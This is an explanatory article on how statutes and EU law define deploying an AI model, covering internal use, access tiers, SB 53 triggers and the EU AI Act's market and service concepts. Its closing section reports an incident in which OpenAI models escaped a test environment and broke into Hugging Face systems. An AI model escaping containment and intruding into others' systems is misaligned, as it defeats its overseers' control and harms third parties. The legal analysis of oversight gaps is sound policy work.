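# What counts as deploying an AI model: internal use, limited access and public release

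## What deployment can mean, and why the definition matters

Deploying a trained AI model can mean starting to use it, even if only inside the company that built it, or making it available to outsiders. Months can pass between these two events, and some models never leave the company. The definition matters because legislators and AI companies attach duties to deployment. Before or at deployment, a developer may have to assess the model for severe risks, report on it to a regulator or publish a document about it.

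### Models, systems and kinds of rule

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. A system is one or more models joined to the other parts people need to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does with its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

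The rules include statutes and codes of practice. A statute is binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act or SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. A code of practice is a set of more detailed commitments that companies choose to sign. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and its signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU's code is not binding in itself, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that it is close to decisive for signatories, because it sets out the measures they use to comply with parts of the Act.

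A frontier safety framework is a document that a developer writes for itself and can rewrite. It usually says that if tests show a model has reached some dangerous level of ability, the company will apply certain safeguards. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a statute, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish one.

### How access widens

Developers rarely go from no users to the whole public in a single move. A typical path has seven steps.

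1. **The training team.** The people building the model run successive checkpoints to see whether training is working.
2. **All staff.** Employees across the company use the model for real work, such as writing code or analysing experiments.
3. **Outside evaluators.** Testers from government institutes or independent organisations look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.
4. **Selected customers.** Chosen companies or trusted testers get access on agreed terms.
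5. **A public preview.** Anyone who signs up can try the model, but the developer labels it provisional or experimental.
6. **A general API or app.** Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, and businesses can build products on it.
7. **Downloadable weights.** Anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and modify it.

The order is common but not fixed. Evaluators sometimes get access to a model before most of the staff do, and a developer can publish weights without ever running an API. A model can also stay at one step for a long time or permanently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies use their own models, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. It also reports that Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool built on a language model, for work on Instagram and Facebook without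 offering it to anyone else.

Step seven is the only one that nobody can undo. A developer can switch off an API or end a preview. Once weights are public, hosting sites can take down their copies, but as Bengio and colleagues note, people who have downloaded the model can keep it and share it again.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out an early scale of this kind, with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. They separate an API that only answers requests from one that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and they divide open release by whether the developer also publishes the training data and code.

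Both scales measure what an outsider can do with a model, so they are of little use for the early steps. They classify a model as "fully closed" whether only its trainers have used it or thousands of employees rely on it every day. Most of the dispute over what deployment means is about the difference between those two situations.

### Two senses of "deploy"

In one sense, to deploy a model or system is to use it. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses the word this way, defining a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A bank that buys software to screen loan applications is a deployer. The firm that built and sold the software is a provider, and the Act uses a separate term, "placing on the market", for its first sale of the software in the Union.

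In the other sense, deploying a model means making it available to someone else. California's SB 53 uses the word this way. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, "deploy" means to make a frontier model available to a third party, with an exception for development and evaluation.

Suppose a developer installs a new coding model on the computers of its 3,000 engineers, and nobody outside the company can reach it. If deployment means use, the company deployed the model when the engineers started working with it. If deployment means making the model available to a third party, the company has not deployed it. Now suppose the same company posts the weights of a different model online, but its own staff never use it. The company has deployed that model in California's sense, while in the EU's sense the deployers are the businesses that download it and run it in their own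 systems.

Legislators have defined "deploy" both broadly and narrowly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and found that most used the word in a way that could cover more than commercial release. Three federal bills and one Vermont bill expressly counted an organisation that operates an AI system for itself as a deployer. Because most of these texts were bills, they are better evidence of how drafters use the word than of the law in force. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, one of the few enacted examples, defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. Colorado has since replaced that act with a new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 14 May 2026.

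Part of the split probably comes from the drafters' different concerns. Several of the state texts with a use-based definition dealt with automated decisions about people, for example in hiring. There the harm comes from whoever runs the system, whether or not they built it, so it makes sense to put duties on the user. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk from a small number of very powerful models, and both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A 2025 US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, similarly defined deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's own custody.

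Developers switch between the senses too. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes two system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "deployed several snapshots" of the model for provisional internal use, while in the card for the next model, Opus 4.7, it described using versions internally "before deploying it". Only the first counts internal use as deployment. Anyone reading a promise to test a model "before deployment" therefore has to find out which event the company means.

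Definitions of the more specific phrase "internal deployment" also differ. It generally means using a model inside the company that developed it, before release or without one. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Pistillo compares this with a definition by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, which allows for a few outside experts to whom the company has given access. A model that an outside evaluator can use is therefore still internal under Acharya and Delaney's definition, but not under that of Stix and colleagues.

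Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. They argue that if the definition covered only models unavailable outside the developer, a model would stop being internally deployed on the day of its release, although staff may go on using it for the same sensitive work.

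### What starts a duty

A trigger is the event that makes a duty begin. The triggers in AI rules fall into three families: training compute, use and availability.

A compute trigger depends on how much computation goes into training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The law covers a developer once it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much computation. A use trigger depends on someone using the model, and an availability trigger depends on someone other than the developer getting access to it.

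One statute can contain all three, as SB 53 does. Its compute threshold determines which models and developers the law covers. Availability determines when the public learns about a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new one. Use is covered separately, in rules that require the largest developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The drafters needed that last phrase because their definition of "deploy" excludes staff use.

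The choice of trigger determines how early a developer must complete an assessment. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, though none of these laws existed then. An availability trigger would have let OpenAI finish its assessment at the end of those six months, while a use trigger would have required one before staff got access. A compute trigger would have applied even earlier, before or during training. Because there is no finished model to test at that point, a compute trigger is better suited to duties such as registering with a regulator or writing a plan than to reporting test results.

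The choice of definition also matters because rules that apply only once a model is made available outside the company miss models that stay inside it. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to assumptions that AI rules took from product regulation: that development ends before deployment starts, that the risk comes from customers' use, and that duties therefore belong at the point of sale. These assumptions fit household appliances reasonably well, but they fit less well when a company's staff work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which the developer has trained to comply with any request. They also fit less well when an internal system can change the company's code and launch training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot can't do.

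Legislators still have good reasons to keep choosing availability as the trigger. A release has a date that customers, researchers and journalists notice, so a regulator can check whether the report came out on time. Internal use often has no such date. Kwon and Casper describe models that pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, gaining tasks and permissions, with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. Anyone writing a trigger based on use therefore has to specify how much use is enough. California's SB 53 uses the word "extensively" without defining it. A threshold set too low would cover every test run by the training team, while one set too high would let a company depend on a model for months before any obligation applied.

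Compute triggers avoid both problems, since a developer can count operations and knows roughly how many it plans to use. But they are a crude measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations does not include. They also describe distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and gains much of its ability with little computation. A capable model can therefore stay below the threshold.

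Compute triggers do cover a finished model that sits on a server while nobody uses it and nobody outside the developer has access to it. Duties that begin with use or release would not yet have started, even though a thief could copy the model's weights, strip out the safeguards and run it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so its drafters treated storing, using and deploying a model as separate activities.

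## Placing a model on the market in EU law

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act relies mainly on an availability trigger called placing on the market. A company becomes the provider of such a model by developing it, or having it developed, and placing it on the Union market under its own name. Most of the Act's duties for these models fall on providers. Article 2 covers companies outside the Union on the same terms as those inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article in its current form.

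The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its *General FAQ* says that enforcement includes fines from 2 August 2026. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. They make an exception for models that can do only a narrow task, such as transcription.

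### The definition, word by word

Article 3(9) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model "for distribution or use on the Union market" and "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not for payment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, did not change either definition. In Article 3, it changed only the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size.

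The terms come from EU product law, the rules on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. The Commission explains the terms in a handbook called the Blue Guide, last updated in 2022, and wants its examples for AI models to be read in line with that guide. Some of the guide applies easily to AI models, but other parts assume a physical object.

The word "first" is harder to apply to AI models than to physical goods. According to DG GROW (2024), the Commission's department for industry and the single market, making available refers to each individual product, and a seller can place each product on the market only once. A factory that sells 10,000 kettles therefore places products on the market 10,000 times. If the safety rules change halfway through, the kettles sold later have to meet the new rules. AI models do not come in separate units like this, since every download is a copy of the same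 weights and an API may serve every customer from the same ones. In the Commission's examples for AI, a model is placed on the market when the model itself first becomes available, so later downloads are not new placings. They still count as making the model available, but the provider's status dates from the first time.

The Act does not define "supply". The Commission counts offering a model through an API as supplying it, even though the customer receives only the model's answers. On a narrower reading, the developer supplies a service and keeps the model. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, supports the Commission's view by listing APIs among the ways to place a model on the market. The phrase "for distribution or use" also supports it, because a customer can use a model without being able to pass it on.

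Whether a product is on the Union market depends partly on whom the offer is aimed at. For online sales, the test in the Blue Guide is whether the seller targets end users in the Union, which it does by directing its activities to a member state by any means. This requires a case-by-case judgement. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) reports that the 2022 edition also treats delivery to an end user in the EU as "irrefutable confirmation" that a product is on the market there. That test would be decisive for a model delivered on a hard drive, but it is less useful for an API, where the seller never delivers the product.

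The Act leaves "commercial activity" undefined as well. The Blue Guide describes it broadly as supply in a business-related context, which can include supply by a non-profit organisation. The boundary has become less clear because, as Cooley notes, the 2022 edition dropped an earlier statement that sales between consumers were generally not commercial. According to a footnote about computing thresholds in the Commission's AI guidelines, an earlier draft used several small models as reference examples. The Commission removed them because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered such models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This is some evidence that the Commission sees non-commercial research releases as outside the Act's intended scope, though the footnote sets no rule about them.

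The definition includes supply "free of charge", so a company can't avoid it by setting the price at zero. Payment and commercial activity are separate questions, and a business that offers a free chatbot to attract customers is still acting commercially.

### The Commission's nine examples

Recital 97 mentions four routes to the market: software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission expanded these into nine examples.

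In four of the nine examples, the recipient gets a copy of the model. The developer may include it in a library or package that programmers install, upload it to a public repository for direct download, supply it as a physical copy, or copy it onto a customer's infrastructure, such as the servers in a bank's data centre. In another four, people may use the model without holding its weights. The developer may offer it through an API or a cloud computing service, or build it into a chatbot on a website or a mobile app in an app store. The ninth example covers the model's use in certain internal processes that support a company's products or affect people's rights, even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

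In the chatbot and app examples, the public uses a system and never deals with the model directly. The Commission still treats launching the chatbot as placing the model on the market. Otherwise, a developer that sold only finished apps could argue that it had never supplied a model to anyone.

In the repository example, the Commission also dates placing on the market to when someone first uploads the model for download, so a developer does not have to wait for a first European user to know that this has happened. None of the nine examples sets a minimum number of users or depends on what the developer calls the release. All of them still require a case-by-case assessment, and a court could disagree with any of them.

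### Models inside other companies' systems

Many models reach Europeans through another company's products. A developer might license its model to a software firm, which adds it to an accounting program and sells that program in Germany. The guidelines call the developer the upstream actor and the software firm the downstream actor.

If the software firm is in the Union market when it first receives the model, the European Commission considers the model placed on the market at that point. The developer is the provider of the model. The software firm may be the provider of the accounting system, with whatever separate duties the Act attaches to systems. (If the developer builds the system itself, Recital 97 reaches a similar result.)

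A developer that supplies a model only outside the Union may still be its provider when the model reaches the Union market. Suppose a developer in California licenses a model to a firm in South Korea, and a year later the Korean firm launches a product in Germany that contains it. In the Commission's view, the model is placed on the Union market when the product is, and the Californian developer is its provider. A provider based outside the Union generally has to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The developer may not know about the launch, but it would be late if it hadn't appointed a representative by then.

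The developer can avoid this result by excluding the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the Union, including its integration into systems intended for sale or use there. The Commission does not prescribe a form for the exclusion. A natural choice would be a licence term that forbids customers from building the model into products for the Union. It would be risky to rely on a vague statement that the model is "not intended for Europe".

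An effective exclusion changes who has to comply with the Act, but the Act still applies to the model. If the Korean firm launches in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the product. It would then have to document a training process it never ran, and get the details from a developer that had told it not to sell there. The Commission's stated aim is that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act. This rule ensures that some company is always responsible, though that company may not be able to comply.

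### When a new version is still the same model

Developers update models constantly, but the Commission usually does not treat an update as a new model with its own first making available.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) quotes the definition of this run as the foundational one, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experiments may come before it and fine-tuning after it. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, whether before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

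Suppose a developer completes a pre-training run in January and releases version 1 in April. In July it releases version 2, which is the same base model with more reinforcement learning. In October it adds a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware. Under the Commission's approach, all three versions are one model, which was placed on the market once, in April. If the developer then releases a model from a new pre-training run in December, that is a second model and a second placing on the market, even if it is called version 2.1.

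The European Commission adopted this broad view because developers compress, merge and distil models in ways that make it hard to say where one ends and another begins. Treating every checkpoint as a new model would also mean new paperwork for every small update. The drawback is that a developer can release a much more capable version without triggering duties tied to a model's first placing on the market. The Commission compensates by making the main duties continuous. Providers must keep their documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout the lifecycle, more thoroughly before key decisions. An upgrade that changes the risks can therefore require a new assessment even though it does not count as a new placing.

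The rule also covers versions that nobody outside the company has seen. If version 1 is on the market and staff are using an unreleased version 2 built on the same pre-training run, version 2 is a later stage of a model the company has already placed on the market, so the continuing duties apply to it. The rule does not cover an unreleased model from a new pre-training run, even if the same staff use it for the same work.

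The date a model was placed on the market also affects its compliance deadline. According to the European Commission, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while models placed since then had to comply from the start. A developer that keeps upgrading a model from before August 2025 therefore seems to keep the later deadline, while a competitor that trained a new model from scratch does not, even if the two products came out on the same day and perform equally well.

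The Commission applies a different test when someone else modifies the model. Under Recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, general-purpose models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission reads this as covering only large changes by outside companies. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign of this is using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the company can't obtain or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently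 reach this level.

Under the two tests, an outside company that adds 50% more training to a model has probably made a new one, but the original developer could double the training and still have the same model. The Blue Guide does not obviously support this difference. One passage allows a product to count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission cites that passage when discussing outside modifiers, but not when discussing a provider's own upgrades. A court that read it more literally could find that a provider's heavily retrained version is a new model. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason for the broad approach, but its discussion of lifecycles does not settle whether a small model that a developer distils from a large one is part of the large model or separate.

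### Free models, blocked APIs and single customers

A company can place a model on the market without charging for it. A start-up that gives away its model's weights to win customers for paid services is supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, and has placed it on the market if people in the Union can get it. A university group that posts a model purely for other researchers has a better argument that it has not placed the model on the market, because its activity may not be commercial. That argument is weaker if a company funds the work to use the results in its products.

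An API that refuses requests from European internet addresses is probably not available on the Union market, at least directly. A few people may get round the block by disguising their location, but if the Blue Guide's targeting test applies to APIs as it does to online shops, they should not change this conclusion, since the developer is not directing its offer at them. However, a firm in Texas could still connect to the API from its own servers, build a product on it and sell that product in France. The developer would then be the provider of the model in the Union unless it had also clearly excluded that kind of use. A careful developer would therefore combine the block with a ban on such use in its terms of service.

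Supplying a copy of a model to one customer is enough to place it on the market. The Commission's example refers to copying the model onto "a customer's own infrastructure", and its rule on downstream companies also requires only one recipient. Similarly, under ordinary product law, a manufacturer that builds a single machine for a single buyer has placed that machine on the market. Supplying a model to one European bank under a confidential contract therefore counts, even if the public never learns that the model exists. If the customer instead commissioned the model and then placed it on the market under its own name, the customer would be the provider.

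### Downloadable weights and the open-source exemptions

Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the Union places the model on the market. The developer is the provider, even when another company runs the repository. The Act's exemptions for open-source models remove only some of the duties that follow from placing a model on the market.

According to the European Commission, a developer can be exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative. The developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission explains that releasing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

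None of the three exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, so providers of the most powerful open models have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may ask for credit and require anyone who redistributes the model to keep the same licence terms. The licence may also include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate to the risk and do not unfairly single out particular users.

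Charging for the model also ends the exemptions, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A developer counts as charging if it offers the model free for academic use but requires payment for commercial use, sells support without which the model would not work, or hosts the model only on its own site and makes visitors pay or see paid advertising.

The 2026 amendments did not relax the Act's approach to open models. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will give the system's provider. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but the version in the amending regulation still excludes general-purpose models from that exemption.

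A developer that publishes weights might also try to exclude the Union market through its licence. It probably could not then claim the open-source exemptions, because a licence that forbids use in the Union does not give everyone the right to use and redistribute the model. The developer would need the exemptions only if the exclusion failed, for example because the wording was not clear enough. It would then be the provider of a model on the Union market and would have the full set of duties.

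## Putting into service and a developer's own use in EU law

The EU AI Act has another trigger, called putting into service, which can apply to an AI system that nobody outside the company uses. It covers systems but not models, whereas the Act's duties on systemic risk fall on providers of general-purpose models. A developer that gives its staff a new coding agent has probably put the agent into service if some of the staff work in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act then also covers the model inside the agent.

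### What putting into service means

Article 3(11), which Pistillo quotes, defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". For example, a software firm puts a system into service when it installs custom scheduling software at a hospital. A hospital that builds its own scheduling software puts it into service when the wards start using it. The hospital is then both provider and deployer.

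In EU product law, "putting into service" extends the rules beyond the moment when a seller makes a product available. According to the Blue Guide, it happens when an end user in the Union first uses a product for its intended purpose. A factory that builds a machine for its own production line never sells it, but the machine can injure workers as easily as a purchased one.

The Act's definitions of placing on the market and putting into service differ in several ways:

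| | Placing on the market | Putting into service |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | AI systems and general-purpose models | AI systems only |
| Who receives it | Anyone who will distribute or use it | A deployer, or the provider itself |
| Commercial activity | Required | Not mentioned |
| Where | On the Union market | In the Union |

The Act does not define "supply". Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making available, so a company can supply a system to itself by giving its staff access. Although supplying something takes two parties in everyday English, reading the Act that way would leave the phrase "for own use" without effect, and courts generally avoid such readings.

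The "intended purpose" of a system is the use its provider has in mind, as shown in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Pistillo argues that if a developer builds a system for its own staff, staff use is the intended purpose. Internal tools rarely come with sales materials, so a regulator would have to rely on technical documents or on what employees were told to do with them. A company could therefore try to describe months of daily use as a trial, though that would be hard to maintain once engineers depended on the system for their ordinary work.

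The words "in the Union" are also unsettled, and they matter most for developers whose staff are mainly in the United States.

### Four routes for AI systems

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the EU AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal models and systems. In the May 2026 revision of his commentary, Pistillo calls the question open and describes four ways the Act could cover an internal system. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the analysis, lists the same four. All four depend on Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, and on the Act's definition of an AI system, which has no condition about whether users work for the company that built the system.

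Putting into service is the most direct and the strongest of the four routes, because the Act mentions own use and the argument needs no unusual reading of any term. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever the provider is based. Since Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply for the provider's own use, a developer from any country would be covered once it gave staff in the Union a system to work with. Kwon and Casper read the Act the same way.

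A more ambitious argument relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The supply has to be part of a commercial activity, but Pistillo points out that the Blue Guide interprets this broadly, and that the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation counts use "in the business of the operator or trader itself" as commercial activity. A developer whose engineers use an internal system to write software faster is using it in its own business. On this reading, giving European staff access to the system would place it on the market even if no customer had access.

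Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and it would leave little difference between that term and "putting into service". Putting into service would cover own use in any context, while placing on the market would cover own use in a business. Almost everything an AI company does with its systems is business, so the terms would nearly always apply together, but legislators presumably defined them separately because they meant different things. The comparison with the deforestation regulation is also weak. That regulation deals with harm done in producing a commodity, so it makes sense to cover a company that uses the commodity itself. For systems, this route adds little to the previous one, but it could matter for models, which cannot be put into service.

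The third route, in Article 2(1)(b), covers users of AI systems, called deployers, that are established or located in the Union, wherever the system was built. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU could qualify as deployers if they use a coding agent built overseas. It seems more natural to treat the company or its European subsidiary as the deployer, because employees use their tools under their employer's authority. In either case, this route by itself creates only a deployer's duties, not those of a provider of general-purpose models.

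The last route is through a system's output. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company builds a highly capable system, uses it only in its offices abroad to speed up AI research, and shares the resulting research with staff in the Union, who use it.

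Under Article 3(3), a company becomes a provider by placing something on the market or putting a system into service, and own use counts as putting into service only if it happens in the Union. A developer that uses a system only outside the Union may therefore not be its provider under the Act. It would still be a deployer, because that definition has no condition about location. The output route would therefore still cover the company, but possibly only as a deployer.

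### The integration argument for models

Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. This suggests that internal use can bring a system, but not a model, within the Act.

Pistillo's main answer is that a developer places a model on the market, in the Act's sense, by building it into a system that its own staff use. The argument has three premises:

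1. Developers use their general-purpose models internally by building them into AI systems.
2. A developer puts such a system into service when its staff start using it.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that its provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts the system into service.

If all three are true, the Act's duties for general-purpose models can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

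The claim about integration is easy to support. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components to become a system. To do useful work, a model needs at least software that passes it inputs and returns its outputs, and an agent that edits code or searches a company's files also needs tools and permissions. Pistillo cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

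There are exceptions. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs also use AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and is not a general-purpose model. A researcher may also run a bare model through a short script to measure its error rate, and it is debatable whether the script turns the model into a system. But hundreds of engineers using a model every day are almost certainly using it through a system.

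The claim that the developer puts these systems into service is easier to challenge. It follows from Article 3(11) if the developer uses the system in the Union for its intended purpose. If only staff in California use the system, the developer has not supplied it for "own use in the Union", so the claim does not follow. Some internal use may also count as research or testing, for which the Act has separate exclusions.

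Pistillo's conclusion depends on this step, though it was less prominent in the 2025 summary. Apollo Research wrote that the Act applies to general-purpose models once a developer integrates them into an internal or external system. The 2026 conclusion adds that the developer must also put the system into service. This matches Recital 97 more closely, but it means the limits on putting into service also limit the argument about models.

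### Whether a recital is enough

The most contested premise concerns Recital 97, whose wording favours Pistillo's position. Under the recital, when a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". But a recital does not have the same force as an article.

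Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital can "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. In other judgments, including *Nilsson* in 1998 and *Karen Millen* in 2014, the court held that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Pistillo uses these later judgments to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 that might widen the Act's exemption for scientific research. An opponent could use them the same way against Recital 97.

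The dispute is about whether Recital 97 interprets the definition of placing on the market or changes it. When a company sells a chatbot, the recital looks like interpretation, because customers use the model through the product. Internal use is harder to fit into the definition. Article 3(10) requires supply for distribution or use "on the Union market", and a tool that only employees can open does not seem to be on any market. A recital cannot extend the definition to such a tool if the wording of the article excludes it.

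The integration argument therefore depends partly on the wide reading of placing on the market, although Pistillo presents integration as the more persuasive of the two. A court would not have to accept that every business use of an internal model places it on the market, only that the wording of Article 3(10) is open enough for the recital to settle this particular case. A court that insists on the ordinary meaning of "market" might still reject that.

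An opponent can also read the recital's reference to putting into service more narrowly. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer, such as a bank that commissioned it. The reference could be there to cover the model in the bank's system, without extending to use by the developer's own staff.

The next sentence of the recital counts against this reading, because it exempts models used for certain "purely internal processes". This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use could never place a model on the market. The drafters may have added it only for reassurance, and the words "in any case" give some support to that view, but the more natural inference is that they thought some internal use would be covered without the exemption.

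Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. It would be strange for a law concerned with risk to exclude internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The Act would then cover an internal system based on a narrow model, such as one that only sorts job applications, but not a more capable system based on a general-purpose model.

This argument is weaker if only the models are outside the Act. The systems built on them would still be covered through the four routes, so a general-purpose system that sorted job applications would be subject to the same duties as a narrow one. Pistillo also notes an opposing point from Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, who describe the duties on model providers as potentially a "light" version of the duties for systems. On that view, it is less surprising if a model falls outside the Act while the system built on it is covered. But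 this does little to address systemic risk, because the Act makes model providers responsible for assessing and reducing that risk. A coding agent could be fully covered as a system without anyone having to assess whether the model inside it was dangerous.

There is a strong case that the Act covers internal systems used in the Union. The case that it also covers internal models is good but less secure, because it depends on how much weight a court gives to Recital 97.

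### Purely internal processes and systemic risk

Even if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, Recital 97 exempts a company's use of its own model for work that stays entirely inside the company, provided that the work is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect people's rights.

The exemption would probably cover a tool that summarises a company's meetings, but probably not one that ranks job applicants, because such a tool can affect their rights. It also seems unlikely to cover a model that runs the company's customer billing, since the company needs billing to provide its service.

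Coding agents are difficult to classify because the recital does not explain what "essential" means. Read narrowly, it covers only processes without which the company could not offer the product. A developer could then argue that its engineers managed without the agent last year and could again. Read broadly, it covers any process the company relies on in practice. That would include many more uses, since AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to a statement by its chief executive cited by Kwon and Casper.

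Suppose a company uses an internal model for AI research, designing and training a successor that it plans to sell next year. This work may be essential to the future product, but customers cannot buy it yet. The recital also does not make clear whether the company must already be providing the product.

In the internal-process example in its guidelines, the Commission treats uses that fall outside this exemption as placing a model on the market. The example gives the integration argument some support, although Pistillo cites it mainly for the wide reading. A court is free to reject the example, and would have to if it rejected both arguments.

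Under the next sentence of the recital, general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most powerful models) "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for serious harm. Its position right after the exemption suggests that it limits the exemption. If so, a company could use a small model for purely internal work without taking on the Act's duties for models, but could not do the same with a model that has systemic risk.

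The narrower reading of "always" is consistent with Article 2(1)(a), which covers model providers only when they place a model on the market in the Union, and with an earlier sentence in Recital 97, which says that the duties apply "once" this has happened. The word "relevant" also suggests that the drafters were referring to duties that already applied for some other reason. A broader reading, in which the duties apply to a systemic-risk model wherever it is and whether or not anyone has placed it on the market, would make the integration argument unnecessary but would conflict with both texts.

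The narrower reading still matters a great deal for frontier developers, whose newest models will usually be above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. For those models, the main issues would be whether the developer has put a coding agent into service in the Union and whether a court accepts the integration argument. It would not matter whether the agent is essential to the business.

### Legal opinion after the 2026 incidents

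The debate became more urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) opens the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* with this incident, and argues that the Act may cover models that were never publicly released and that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Andrš considers the issue especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since a company may use such systems without ever releasing them.

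This is a moderate position, and the text of the Act supports it. But the Act less clearly covers the Hugging Face incident than it does an ordinary coding agent. The models escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI could argue that a model under evaluation is still being tested and has not been put into service. The answer might depend on what else staff were using the internal model for at the time, and where.

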